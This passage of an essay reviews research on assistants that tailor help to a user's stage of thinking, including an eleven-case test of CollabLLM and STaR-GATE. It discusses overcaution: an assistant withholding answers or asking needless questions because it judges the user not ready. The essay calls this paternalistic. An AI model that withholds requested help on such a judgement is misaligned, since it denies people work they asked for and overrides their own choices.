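with the first two on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant commits at 0.9 while the user's clarity is 0.2, and the user spends 50 minutes revising, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 36. With a clarity of 0.9 it would be 4.5. This has an awkward gap. If the office worker accepts the plan and never revises it, the score is 0, although that may be the worst outcome of all. The measure of false satisfaction could catch it by comparing how pleased he is at the end of the conversation with how pleased he is some time later, but that requires somebody to contact him again.

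The paper proposes matching the help to the user's stage of thinking. The assistant would identify the kind of task and the stages people usually go through, infer which stage the user has reached, and choose a kind of help that suits that stage. For an essay, it would ask about the main idea if the user had only a topic, and write a draft if the user had a full outline. The screen would show the stage and let the user correct it. This is a plan for research, and the paper includes no trial of such an assistant.

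This wouldn't be enough for the founder in Leeds, because a clear goal can still rest on a false belief. The founder might have a complete outline of the business, a budget and a launch date, and so seem ready for help with drafting. The training methods don't address the false belief either, because they reward an assistant for delivering what the user had in mind, which in this case is a launch plan.

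### Eleven cases

To support the objection, Jo and colleagues gave eleven requests to CollabLLM and the STaR-GATE model, each with and without background about the user. The requests covered writing, study advice, maths and coding. CollabLLM often answered too soon, and the STaR-GATE model often asked needless questions.

One user wanted the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a small matrix and was unsure of their own attempt. CollabLLM worked through the whole solution, even when the background described a student who didn't understand why the method works. The STaR-GATE model asked which aspects of the matrix the user found "most interesting". Another user's Python program printed the wrong variable. CollabLLM fixed it, while the STaR-GATE model asked how the user usually approached troubleshooting. When asked to improve a paragraph of a children's story, the STaR-GATE model asked about the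 user's social life.

The needless questions are to be expected from a model whose practice conversations all contained questions. But eleven cases can show only that these failures happen. The researchers wrote the requests, invented the background, decided what the ideal reply would be and judged the results themselves. They didn't run an ordinary assistant for comparison, so the cases can't show whether either training method made things better or worse. The cases also can't show how often the failures occur, because the requests didn't come from real use.

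The records also have errors. In four of the cases, replies supposedly written without the background mention facts found only in it. In one, CollabLLM refers to a teacher who "didn't mention APIs", a detail that wasn't in the request. In their comment on the same case, the researchers say CollabLLM gave a full solution at once, but the reply they print suggests a simpler project and asks which features to start with.

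Their judgements are also debatable. For the broken program, they wanted the assistant to ask what output the user expected and help them find the bug. That may be right for the schoolchild in the background note, but without the note, the request could equally have come from someone who needed a working program quickly.

### Who decides that a user isn't ready?

Many people want the finished product, and they may know their own needs better than the assistant does. An engineer who asks for eigenvalues doesn't need a lesson. An assistant that withholds the answer because it infers that the user should think more is being paternalistic, and it will sometimes be wrong about who is asking. Jo and colleagues acknowledge this tension. They note that users differ in how much friction they will tolerate, and that some won't welcome help with reflection. They leave developers to decide when a user's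 long-term interest should outweigh the immediate request, and call for studies with real people to find the balance.

The objection is strongest against withholding an answer, which an assistant rarely has to do. It can give the eigenvalues (1 and 3) and offer to explain the method. The engineer then has only one extra sentence to read, and the student can ask for the explanation. This works less well if the first answer itself causes the harm, as when a student copies the solution or the office worker stops thinking about kennels. In those cases the assistant could ask "Do you want the answer, or help working it out?" and then do what the user chooses.

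The fair response to the founder is probably to recommend a test of demand, explain why, and write the plan anyway if the founder still wants it. Training could reward this response as easily as it rewards asking questions, but it would need a simulated founder like the one proposed earlier for testing, and a score that doesn't treat the founder's satisfaction as success.
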